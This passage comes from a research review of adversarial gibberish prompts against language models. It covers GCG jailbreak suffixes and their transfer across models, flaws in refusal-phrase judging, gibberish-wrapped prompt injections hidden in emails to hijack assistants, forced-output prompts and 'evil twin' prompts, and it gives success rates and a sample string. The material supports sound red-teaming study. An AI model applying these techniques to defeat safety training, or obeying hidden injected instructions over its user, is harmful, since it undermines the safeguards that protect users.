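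Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found a similar pattern among five older open models. Gibberish from the other four models worked on Llama 2 for at most 1% of instructions and on Qwen2.5 for at most 5%, but it worked on Vicuna for 52% to 73%. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on how weak the target is. These figures count an instruction as a success if the gibberish worked at either the start or the end of it. Suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of instructions when placed only at the end, and for 73% when the researchers also tried them at the start.

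The claim about many requests holds up better. AdvBench is repetitive, with 25 instructions containing the word "bomb", so the new instructions in the 2023 test may not have differed much from the earlier ones. Meade and colleagues therefore took suffixes found on 25 AdvBench instructions and tried them on four other test sets, which included requests for hate speech and questions on controversial topics. On models that the suffixes could break at all, they worked nearly as well on three of these sets as on AdvBench, and less well on the fourth.

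Not every suffix is this general. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG on Gemma 2 2B to find 1,200 suffixes, each for a single instruction, and tried every one on 741 instructions. The number of instructions a suffix worked for varied widely.

### The same refusals, but different robustness

Meade and colleagues also found that suffixes worked much less well on models trained on preferences between replies, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, than on models that had only learned to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Even searches run directly on preference-trained models often failed, and on Llama-2-13B the suffixes raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. On models with only supervised fine-tuning, suffixes started to work within the first few rounds of the search.

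Two models that were easy to break with suffixes rarely gave harmful replies to plainly worded harmful requests. One, fine-tuned to imitate Llama-2-7B, gave harmful replies to 0.2% of the plain requests, compared with 0% for Llama-2-7B itself, but had not learned that model's resistance to suffixes. The other, fine-tuned on data that included a few hundred safety examples, gave harmful replies to 2.1%.

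This supports the idea that safety training can work on ordinary requests but fail on unusual text. But whether the training data contained gibberish can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2's safety training probably contained little text like GCG's suffixes and still protected the model much better than imitation did. The amount of safety training may matter as well as the kind, and the comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

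### When the opening misleads

The focus on openings can lead researchers to overcount successes. A common test, which Meade and colleagues call brittle, searches the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The test therefore counts nonsense as a success, along with replies that open cheerfully but contain nothing harmful after that.

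Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured how much difference this makes. With GCG suffixes attached, 93.3% of replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% to be harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. The phrase test doesn't work for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, because that reasoning rarely contains the stock phrases, whether or not the model ends up complying.

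A reply can also open with a refusal and then comply. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of replies from an Anthropic model that five AI judges had all called harmful. About a fifth opened by refusing or by taking a defensive or educational tone. Most of these went on to supply the requested content, for instance as a list of things to watch out for. GCG with an affirmative target would steer away from such replies, because they have a high loss. A judge who reads only the beginning would also miss them. Meade and colleagues cut replies off after 64 tokens, so they may have undercounted such successes.

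Even judges who read whole replies can disagree. The five AI judges in Franco's study rated the same 6,840 replies, and the share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. For Llama-2-7B, with a separate suffix for each instruction, Zou and colleagues reported a rate of 56%, while Eddoubi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, reported 40%. Some of that difference probably comes from the judging, so rates are safest to compare within a single study.

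### A model that doesn't write from left to right

Most language models write one token after another, so the opening of a reply influences everything that follows. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills in tokens throughout it over several passes. Later words can then influence earlier ones, and an affirmative opening may have less effect on the rest.

Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, tried GCG on LLaDA, an open diffusion model. They mostly used its base version, which had no training in following instructions, and picked 50 AdvBench instructions that didn't produce harmful text on their own. Suffixes largely failed, even when the search started from one found on an ordinary model. The output was often nonsense or repetition, and sometimes a list of headings with nothing under them. Changing a few tokens of the instruction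 itself worked substantially better.

The loss also poorly predicted which versions would work. Among ten altered versions of one instruction, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss. In 11% of the searches that edited the instruction, the program found a working version and then moved on to one that didn't work.

The failure of the suffixes is only weak evidence that diffusion models are robust. Estimating the loss takes many runs of a diffusion model, so the main suffix search tested 1,920 candidates per instruction, less than 1% of the number in GCG's published settings. The success of the small edits is also hard to interpret, because Neyroud and Corley counted any harmless output as a refusal, including gibberish. Some of the edits may have helped a base model produce an answer without overcoming any refusal. The attacks overwhelmingly failed on the version trained to follow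 instructions.

### Suffixes on newer models

Direct searches on newer open models give mixed results. Tan and colleagues got harmful replies from GPT-OSS-20B to only 4.0% of AdvBench instructions, and to 12.3% of a set of harmful coding requests, where bad intent may be harder to recognise. They suggest that larger models are harder to attack, but their three models came from different companies and were trained differently, so size may not be the reason. They also tested about 20,000 candidates per search, less than a tenth of the usual number, and the automated search methods described earlier are much stronger than GCG. A determined attacker could probably get a rate well above 4.0%.

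Newer models aren't always harder to break. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes worked for 94% of instructions on a Mistral model from 2024, more than twice the rate on Llama 2 from 2023. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), the same search settings gave an average loss of 0.053 on Mistral-7B and 1.926 on Llama-3.1-8B for the target "Sure, here is". A loss of 1.926 means the model has at most a 15% chance of producing that opening. The Mistral suffixes never worked on Google's Gemma models.

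Few researchers have published tests of gibberish suffixes on recent commercial models. The clearest results come from Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They placed gibberish around instructions hidden in emails and other documents, to make an AI assistant follow those instructions instead of its user's. They selected strings that worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The success rate was 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Following a hidden instruction is different from answering a refused request, so these results don't measure how often gibberish overcomes refusals. But they fit the other evidence that gibberish transfers poorly between unrelated models.

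A working suffix may still exist for GPT-5, even though suffixes found on Qwen transfer poorly to it. Outsiders can't run GCG on GPT-5 because OpenAI hasn't released its weights, and the suffixes from Qwen may be far from the best ones.

Franco attacked two more recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests but no GCG suffixes. The most similar attacks were six fixed disguises, including ciphers, base64 text encoding, and stock role-play templates. These succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks in which another language model rewrites the request after each failure worked far more often, and the strongest succeeded for 8.5% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. This comparison slightly favors the rewriting attacks, because they had several tries per request and each disguise had one. But even if every successful disguise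 had worked on a different request, the six together would have succeeded for only about 1% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

Franco concludes that the remaining weakness is "contextual, not lexical", meaning that attacks succeed by putting the request in a new setting rather than by scrambling its text. The data mostly support this, although some of the failed disguises, such as the role-play templates, were also readable settings. A later version of the study added Fable 5.1, on which a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback succeeded for 7.6% of requests, nearly as many as the 8.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. Writing new, readable text for each request may therefore matter more than adapting to refusals.

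A suffix copied from an old paper is also a fixed string and would probably do badly on these models, but nobody seems to have published the test. Attackers now have less reason to use gibberish, because rewriting a request in plain language doesn't require a model's weights. Plain language can also work better even when the weights are available. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues hijacked the assistant in 45% of attempts with readable text written by GPT-5, and in 24% with GCG.

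## Gibberish that makes a model output a chosen text

When a suffix is added to a request the model would refuse, the model still has a readable request to respond to. Cherepanova and Zou removed the request, so the user's whole message was 20 tokens of gibberish. They measured how often GCG could find a message that made a chatbot write a particular sentence, word for word. The Hennepin Avenue prompt was one of the messages that worked.

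The researchers took 200 target sentences from each of four sources: the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first lines of corporate emails, and AdvBench's harmful strings. For each target, they ran GCG for 1,000 rounds on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat and two sizes of Vicuna. They then generated a reply by always picking the model's most likely next token, and counted a success if the reply contained the exact target.

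| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Exact matching counts near misses as failures. For example, one prompt got Vicuna-7B to describe "Moskva" as the second and final studio album by a Russian group, as intended, but the reply named the wrong group. Cherepanova and Zou therefore also measured how similar each reply was to the target text, using a separate model that turns sentences into embeddings. When they accepted any reply with a similarity above 0.9 out of 1, the success rate for Vicuna-7B rose from 66% to 80% on Wikipedia and from 81% to 83% on AdvBench. Near misses are probably more common on Wikipedia because its sentences contain many unusual names.

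### What makes a target reachable

Short targets were much easier to produce. For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on Llama-2-7B.

Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of a reply, because each later token also depends on the reply so far. But this dependence can also make later tokens of the target easier to produce. After "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in", the word "Minneapolis" is likely almost regardless of the prompt. A simpler explanation for why longer targets are harder to produce is that an exact match requires every token of the target to be the model's first choice. If each token had a 95% chance of that, a 10-token target would match 60% of the time and a 25-token target only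 28% of the time.

Lengthening the prompts from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia text and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

Prompt length also limits how many different texts a model can be made to output. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives only one reply to each prompt, so with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the $V^{20}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens have at most $V^{20}$ different replies. There are $V^{25}$ strings of 25 tokens, so almost none of them can be the opening of such a reply. This doesn't rule out ordinary sentences, which are a tiny fraction of all strings.

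The evidence on whether texts with lower perplexity are easier to elicit is mixed. Texts from Wikipedia and AdvBench had lower average perplexity than the headlines and emails, and the search succeeded on them more often. But this comparison covers only four collections, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual sentences. The search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the targets were strings of random tokens, which have very high perplexity.

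As with the random targets in *Claudini*, the search may have missed working prompts for many of the other strings.

### Which next tokens a short prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler case, with a single token as the target. They put a prompt of at most $k$ tokens in front of a fixed text $x_0$. A token $y$ is reachable if some such prompt makes it the model's most likely next token. If $R_k(x_0)$ is the set of reachable tokens, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and targets when

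$$\Pr\{\, y \notin R_k(x_0) \,\} \leq \epsilon$$

For example, with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at least 97% of the targets.

The fixed texts were snippets of Wikipedia, and the models were Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b, all open models from 2023. With prompts of up to ten tokens, the researchers could make the model output the token that came next in the article over 97% of the time. They could reach the 75 tokens that were most likely under the model at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from the most to the least likely token, they reached 46% of them on Falcon-7b. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of targets that prompts of this length can reach.

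The 97% overstates the prompts' effect, since some of those tokens would have been the model's first choice without any prompt. More surprisingly, prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely. Among the tokens the search reached, the unlikely ones didn't need longer prompts than the likely ones. A token's initial probability therefore seems to affect whether a search succeeds, but not how long the prompt has to be.

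Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are unreachable for a single attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens influence one another. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output far enough from the desired one, $k$ extra tokens can't correct it. The upper limit on what they can correct grows in proportion to $k$. This is consistent with longer prompts working better, but the theorem doesn't cover a full model, which has many layers with other components between them.

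Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reached an almost opposite result by letting the input be any list of numbers instead of the embeddings of real tokens. They proved that almost every transformer of the usual design can produce any final-layer output. Their proof rests on the way these models are built. A typical component computes

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$$

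where LN is a normalisation step that keeps its output within a fixed size, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is bounded too. Getting a desired output $y$ requires an input with $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side maps any large enough ball around zero into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required input. Every component can therefore produce any output, and so can a stack of them.

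Jiang and Haghtalab point out that their theorems do not directly apply to typed prompts, which are limited to real tokens, or to replies written one token at a time. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that every text has a gibberish prompt that makes the model output it.

### A model trained to forget Harry Potter

Cherepanova and Zou also tried GCG on a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. With 60 targets about the books, the search succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 66% on the original model. They concluded that the fine-tuning made this text harder, but not impossible, to produce.

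The drop suggests that the fine-tuning had some effect, but the successes are poor evidence that the model still remembered the books, because the researchers supplied the exact wording of each target and searched for a prompt that would produce it. Some targets were even false, so the model could not have been recalling them from the books. One describes Hermione's cat as white and named Snowy, while in the books it is a ginger cat called Crookshanks.

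Jiang and Haghtalab chose input embeddings that made the last layer of GPT-2 decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 New York Times article. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so the model can't have seen the article in training. So when someone has searched for an input that produces a particular text, the output alone doesn't show that the model had memorised that text.

Cherepanova and Zou report no results for the fine-tuned model on unrelated targets. The model may have become harder to steer towards any text, in which case part of the drop from 66% to 36% is not specific to Harry Potter.

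### Structure in the gibberish

Some working prompts contain obvious hints. This one made Vicuna-7B write "Are these numbers consistent with your expectations":

`Est loro tychzahlERR peroisson consistedinentonos\\ English these numbers considerable Representatives your expectation`

On average, though, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in the target, and prompts with more shared tokens weren't significantly more successful. Other tokens were related to the source of the text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although those words never occurred in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The models had probably seen many Wikipedia pages in training, and "wiki" may make that style of sentence more likely.

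By perplexity, the gibberish looked no more orderly than random tokens. On a logarithmic scale, Llama-2-7B gave the gibberish prompts an average perplexity of 11.7, random strings 11.6 and ordinary prompts 4.1. Cherepanova and Zou therefore also calculated conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token $Y$ when the token before it, $X$, is known:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

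Suppose that in some collection of text, "New" is followed by "York" half the time and by "Jersey" the other half. With logarithms to base 2, the uncertainty after "New" is 1 bit. If "York" always followed, the uncertainty would be 0. The formula averages this uncertainty over all preceding tokens, weighted by how often each occurs.

Gibberish prompts had a conditional entropy of 13.08, between ordinary prompts at 12.06 and random strings at 13.35. This is consistent with their high perplexity, because the prompts can share patterns that are rare in normal writing. Conditional entropy measures patterns within the collection itself, while perplexity measures how poorly a text fits what the language model learned in training.

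The entropy figures need some caution, however. Each model had only 800 prompts of 20 tokens, or 16,000 tokens. In a random sample that small, most tokens occur only once or twice, so raw counts would make the next token look almost certain and put the conditional entropy near 0, not above 13. Cherepanova and Zou may have corrected for this or calculated a slightly different quantity. The lower value for gibberish could also come mostly from frequent reuse of tokens like "wiki" rather than from any consistent word order.

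Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for gibberish equivalents of ordinary prompts and found another difference between the two. For the two models whose training data they could check, the gibberish used rarer tokens than the ordinary prompts did. It also used its tokens more evenly. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally common, gibberish for the small open model Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and ordinary prompts scored 0.80.

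They suggest that models may have learned too little about rare tokens, which could give those tokens a stronger signal during the search. But most tokens in a vocabulary are fairly rare, so a search that doesn't favour common words would end up with many rare ones anyway.

Cherepanova and Zou also compared the model's internal state at the end of each prompt. In Llama 2, gibberish formed a cluster separate from both random strings and ordinary prompts. AutoPrompt's prompts fell in the same cluster, though the method succeeded on only 15% of the Wikipedia targets for the 7B model, compared with 40% for GCG. The clustering is therefore not specific to GCG, although the two methods are closely related.

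### How easily the prompts break

Cherepanova and Zou took the working prompts and deleted, replaced or reordered tokens at random, with five random trials for each prompt and type of change. For the 7B models, they report these results:

| Change | Share of working prompts that stopped working |
|---|---|
| Delete or replace one token | over 70% |
| Delete or replace two or more tokens | over 90% |
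| Reorder four or more tokens | over 95% |
| Remove all punctuation (Llama 2) | 97% |

The first figure is a little uncertain. In the introduction, they write that removing one token cuts the success rate to below 20%, which would mean that over 80% of the prompts stopped working.

The first two rows are consistent with each change having an independent chance of breaking a prompt. If 30% of prompts survive one change, about 9% should survive two. The punctuation result is less striking than it looks, because most of the Llama 2 prompts contain punctuation and many contain a lot. Removing all the punctuation therefore often deletes several tokens, and deleting any two tokens already breaks most prompts.

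In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested which tokens matter. They collected 208 ten-token gibberish prompts that each made Pythia-6.9B write a chosen continuation, then deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts, and about 20% of all the tokens were unnecessary. The unnecessary tokens were often digits, punctuation or bits of code. Some are probably padding, since the search has to fill a fixed number of positions.

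The last token of the prompt could almost never be deleted. It usually leads naturally into the continuation, even when nothing else in the prompt makes sense. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the gibberish never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation is about as common as a pair in normal text.

Next they tried replacing each token in the shortened prompts with each of 10,000 common ones. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one replacement that left the continuation unchanged, but the average number of such replacements was only 303, or 3% of those tried. A random replacement will therefore usually change the continuation, but someone who can test thousands will often find one that doesn't.

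Some tokens had only a few possible replacements, and these tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others could be swapped for many unrelated tokens but not deleted. In a few cases, a replacement changed the output in a sensible way. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one gibberish prompt changed a phrase about the largest city in Arizona to one about the largest city in Canada. So at least some tokens keep something like their normal meaning.

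Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in ordinary Wikipedia prompts without changing what Pythia wrote next. These prompts had more tokens to spare than the gibberish because they were longer, at about 39 tokens rather than ten. Shuffling the tokens damaged ordinary prompts about as much as gibberish, and the last token mattered most in both.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang found the same imbalance in 17 open models and in a small model they trained on children's stories. One gibberish prompt for the small model ended in "puzzle!". Deleting the exclamation mark changed the model's behaviour more than five times as much as deleting any other token. The most influential token was often punctuation, which may partly explain why removing punctuation broke so many of Cherepanova and Zou's prompts.

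The less influential tokens can still matter. In earlier work, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, which usually changed a model's behaviour more for gibberish than for ordinary prompts. Even a modest change in the probabilities can prevent an exact match.

### Harmful targets and safety training

In all four models, AdvBench strings were easier to produce than any of the harmless texts. Cherepanova and Zou conclude from this that safety training may not extend to text as unusual as the gibberish prompts.

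The success rates alone don't establish this conclusion, because the collections differ in other ways. AdvBench strings had low perplexity, which may have made them easier to elicit whatever their content, and the comparison doesn't control for length. The result also depends on the scoring. Under the looser similarity test, Vicuna-13B's rate was 84% for Wikipedia and 80% for AdvBench, so harmful text was no longer the easiest, though AdvBench still led 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

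Comparing models on the same targets avoids some of these problems. Llama 2 had more direct safety training than Vicuna, which mostly learned by imitating ChatGPT's replies. If that training protected against gibberish prompts, the gap between the two models should have been largest on harmful targets. But Llama-2-13B's success rate was 45% lower than Vicuna-13B's on the harmful targets in AdvBench, and 58% to 70% lower on the three harmless collections. Llama 2 seems harder to steer in general, with no extra protection against harmful text. The two families also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

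The best evidence in the study comes from a comparison with a readable prompt, "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target. The figures below are the average loss per token of the target:

| Model | Readable: Wikipedia | Readable: AdvBench | Gibberish: Wikipedia | Gibberish: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.90 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
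| Llama-2-13B | 1.57 | 2.19 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With the readable prompt, the harmful strings had a higher loss than the Wikipedia sentences in all four models, as expected after safety training. With gibberish, the order reversed in all four. Low perplexity alone can't easily explain this, because the targets were the same for both prompts.

This supports the view that the models' reluctance to write harmful text depends on a recognisable request. But safety training may affect gibberish prompts too, and a thousand rounds of GCG may be enough to overcome the effect. To help separate these explanations, one could compare how quickly the loss falls for harmful and harmless targets of similar length and perplexity, or run the same searches on the models before their safety training. Cherepanova and Zou report neither test.

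Writing one toxic sentence is also different from giving harmful help, since a model could write the sentence and then refuse to continue. Rando and Vaiter (2026) later tested four older open models in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*. They found that gibberish alone could lead to full harmful replies for 52% to 90% of their targets, but that these attacks took much more searching than ones that include a readable request. A readable request can trigger a refusal, but it also gives the model a topic, which gibberish alone has to convey without readable text.

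## Gibberish that works like a given ordinary prompt

The prompts in the last section each made a model write one fixed text. An ordinary prompt can lead to many different texts. Someone who asks a chatbot ten times to describe how stars form, for example, will probably get ten different answers. Melamed and colleagues searched for gibberish that makes a model give each possible answer about as often as the original prompt does. They call such a string the evil twin of the original.

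A prompt and its twin look different but get similar replies. This is roughly the opposite of an adversarial image, like the panda picture that looks the same as the original but gets a different label. A perfect twin of a refused request would get the same refusal, so a twin isn't in itself a jailbreak.

### How to compare two prompts

Let $x^*$ be the original prompt, $x$ a candidate twin, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two prompts is

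$$\mathrm{KL}(x^* \,\|\, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x^*)}\big[\log p(y \mid x^*) - \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

This measure is the average drop in the log-probability of replies to the original prompt when the candidate replaces that prompt. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two prompts give every reply the same probability.

Suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no". If the original prompt gets "yes" 80% of the time and the candidate gets it 50% of the time, the divergence is $0.8 \log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \log(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19.

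Nobody can list every reply of a real model, so Melamed and colleagues sample $n$ replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the original prompt and use the average over those:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\log p(y_i \mid x^*) - \log p(y_i \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets doesn't contain $x$, so it is the same for every candidate prompt. Minimizing the average therefore means maximizing $\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x)$, which is the logarithm of the probability that $x$ would produce exactly these $n$ replies in $n$ independent tries. So the closest prompt, judged by the sample, is the one that makes the sampled replies most likely, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. In the yes-or-no example, 100 sampled replies would contain about 80 yeses, and the prompt most likely to produce that sample is one that gets "yes" about 80% of the time.

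The negative of this sum is the loss from earlier sections added up over $n$ target texts, so GCG can minimize this loss without significant modification. The search requires only the replies, not the original prompt.

### Twins for 100 instructions

Melamed and colleagues drew 100 instructions at random from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chatbots, and sampled 100 replies to each from Vicuna-7B. For a readable comparison, they showed the replies to GPT-4 and asked it for short prompts that could have produced them. They then ran GCG from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) and from one of GPT-4's prompts (a warm start).

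The warm-start prompts were closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92% of comparisons. The search had an advantage, because it started with a guess from GPT-4 and adjusted it to lower the same measure that decided the comparison, while GPT-4 had to guess from the replies alone, without feedback. The cold start is a fairer test of what a search can find unaided, and it won 54% of comparisons, roughly a tie with GPT-4.

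For the instruction about stars, they report these divergences:

| Prompt | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 0 |
| What leads to the creation of new stars? (GPT-4) | 16.3 |
| `Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect` (search) | 4.4 |

With natural logarithms, a typical reply to the original is $e^{16.3}$, or about 12 million, times less likely after GPT-4's question, but only about 80 times less likely after the gibberish. Both factors are large because small differences per token multiply over a whole reply. In a 100-token reply, each token would on average be about 15% less likely after GPT-4's question and 4% less likely after the gibberish.

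Rakotonirina and colleagues cite this pair as a case in which models are more likely to provide information about star formation after gibberish than after a sensible question. The divergence scores don't quite show that, because they compare exact wording. A paraphrase scores badly even if it only changes how replies tend to begin. "What leads to" also asks for causes, while the original asks for a process. GPT-4's question may well have got good answers about stars that were worded differently.

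A divergence of 4.4 is also a weaker guarantee than it may appear. A prompt that behaved exactly like the original 1.2% of the time, and produced unrelated text otherwise, would get the same score. Melamed and colleagues justify this measure partly by Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two prompts can differ in the probability they give to any set of replies. The limit is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is about 1.5 for a divergence of 4.4. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing for any divergence above 2.

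The results vary a lot between instructions. For a prompt about the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the warm-start search returned GPT-4's readable question unchanged, with a divergence of 1.2. For the prompt "I started eating healthier", the same search ended at a divergence of 23.9, so the prompt it found behaved little like the original.

Some of the gibberish is also partly legible, even after a cold start. The cold-start twin of "When were atomic weapons first used?" contains "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear", and most of a Russian word for "used". Few people would write such a prompt, but someone who knows both languages could guess its topic.

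### Twins on other models

To see whether the twins worked elsewhere, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 warm-start twins found on Vicuna-7B to other models. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply answered the original prompt, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 3 (faithfully). Some of the results, for models that have all since been superseded:

| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
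| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

The twins were made for Vicuna-7B, so its 71 top ratings are the baseline for the other models. Gemini Pro got slightly more top ratings but failed completely more than twice as often.

This is much better transfer than most gibberish suffixes achieved on unrelated models, but a suffix has to overturn a refusal, while a twin only has to convey a harmless instruction. The readable fragments probably help with that. For example, the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" was `Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno`, and "két" is Hungarian for "two". Testing the same models on the fragments alone, such as "aerate soil két ways", would show whether the rest of the string matters for any model other than Vicuna.

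Melamed and colleagues studied how twins transfer between models of different sizes. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order, with cold starts and 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Twins found on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the model with 6.9 billion. Twins found on the larger model had an average divergence of 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest. The researchers conclude that twins transfer well from large models to small ones and worse in the other direction.

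Part of this asymmetry arises because divergences tend to be lower on the small models, whatever the source of the twins. It is fairer to compare transferred twins with twins found on the receiving model itself. By that measure, moving down from 6.9 billion to 70 million parameters raises divergence by 4.7 and moving up raises it by 8.7, so the asymmetry remains.

### Shuffled and missing tokens

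If a twin were just a collection of hints, the order of its tokens shouldn't matter much. Melamed and colleagues randomly shuffled the tokens of each original and its twin, and measured how far each moved from its unshuffled version. Shuffling changed the original more than its twin in every pair for the Pythia models and in 97% of pairs for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but in only 25% for Mistral-7B. For Vicuna, the figure was 52% with cold-start twins and 39% with warm-start ones.

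There doesn't seem to be a general rule about how much word order matters in gibberish. With Vicuna, warm-start twins depended more on order than cold-start ones, possibly because they keep phrases from GPT-4's sentence. Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, going from 63% with a cold start to 84% with a warm one.

Melamed and colleagues also expected a twin's effect to come mostly from a few meaningful tokens, with the odd-looking ones making little difference. But when they replaced any of the first six tokens in a twin with the unknown-word marker, the change nearly always had some effect in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, so even the odd-looking tokens seem to contribute something.

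### Can a twin be readable?

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways to make the search prefer ordinary language. Adding a fluency penalty made most twins worse. (The sign of the penalty in their published formula seems to be a misprint, since as written it would reward unlikely text.) Separately, they removed about 15,000 of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens to leave those common in English, which made little difference.

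Although worse than unrestricted gibberish, the penalised twins still beat GPT-4's guesses in 81% of comparisons, and the twins with the smaller vocabulary did so in 94%. Neither kind was properly readable. With the penalty, for example, the twin of the atomic weapons question became `createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used`, with a divergence of only 0.7.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the search produces gibberish because it solves the wrong problem. Given an answer $y$, the probability that a prompt $x$ led to it is, by Bayes' rule,

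$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

GCG maximises the first factor and ignores the second, the probability that anyone would write the prompt. Restoring the second factor amounts to adding a fluency penalty, so what is new is mostly the search method.

They first train a model on reversed text so that it can generate a question backwards from an answer, and they use that question as the starting point. At each step, the program proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token or two, and it samples new tokens from a language model's predictions instead of using a gradient. It then accepts or rejects the edit at random, using a rule that favours edits that raise $p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$ but sometimes accepts ones that lower it. This is a standard statistical method called Metropolis-Hastings sampling.

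In tests on 371 factual questions with Llama-3.2-1B, the sampled prompts were more fluent than those from any other method, and made the right answer slightly less likely than the real questions did. Plain GCG made the right answer much more likely than the real questions did, but its prompts were almost pure gibberish. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", sampling produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", which is clumsy but clearly a question.

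The starting point mattered a great deal. GCG with a fluency penalty produced gibberish from a random start, but came fairly close to the sampling method when it also started from the reversed model's question. So attempts to find readable prompts may have failed partly because of where the search began. Melamed and colleagues also started from readable text, but used a much weaker fluency penalty.

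Nando Tezoh and colleagues had an easier task, however, because many sensible questions have "Roger Federer" as their answer, while a twin has to match 100 full replies to one particular instruction. Their results come from a single small model, and even there readability had a drawback. In the four examples they print, only two of the readable prompts appear next to the intended answer, compared with one of the plain GCG prompts, which suggests that readable prompts often miss.

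### A token-by-token reply

Rakotonirina and colleagues think the twins are less mysterious than they look. The previous section covered many of their results on Pythia-6.9B, including the importance of the last token. They repeated the main tests on two other Pythia models and three models from OLMo, another open family with public training data.

They took fragments of Wikipedia articles and let the model continue each one, always picking the most likely token. They discarded continuations that resembled the real article, to avoid memorised text, then searched for ten tokens that produce exactly the same continuation. Unlike the twins of Melamed and colleagues, these have to match one short text perfectly, and the model's other possible replies don't matter.

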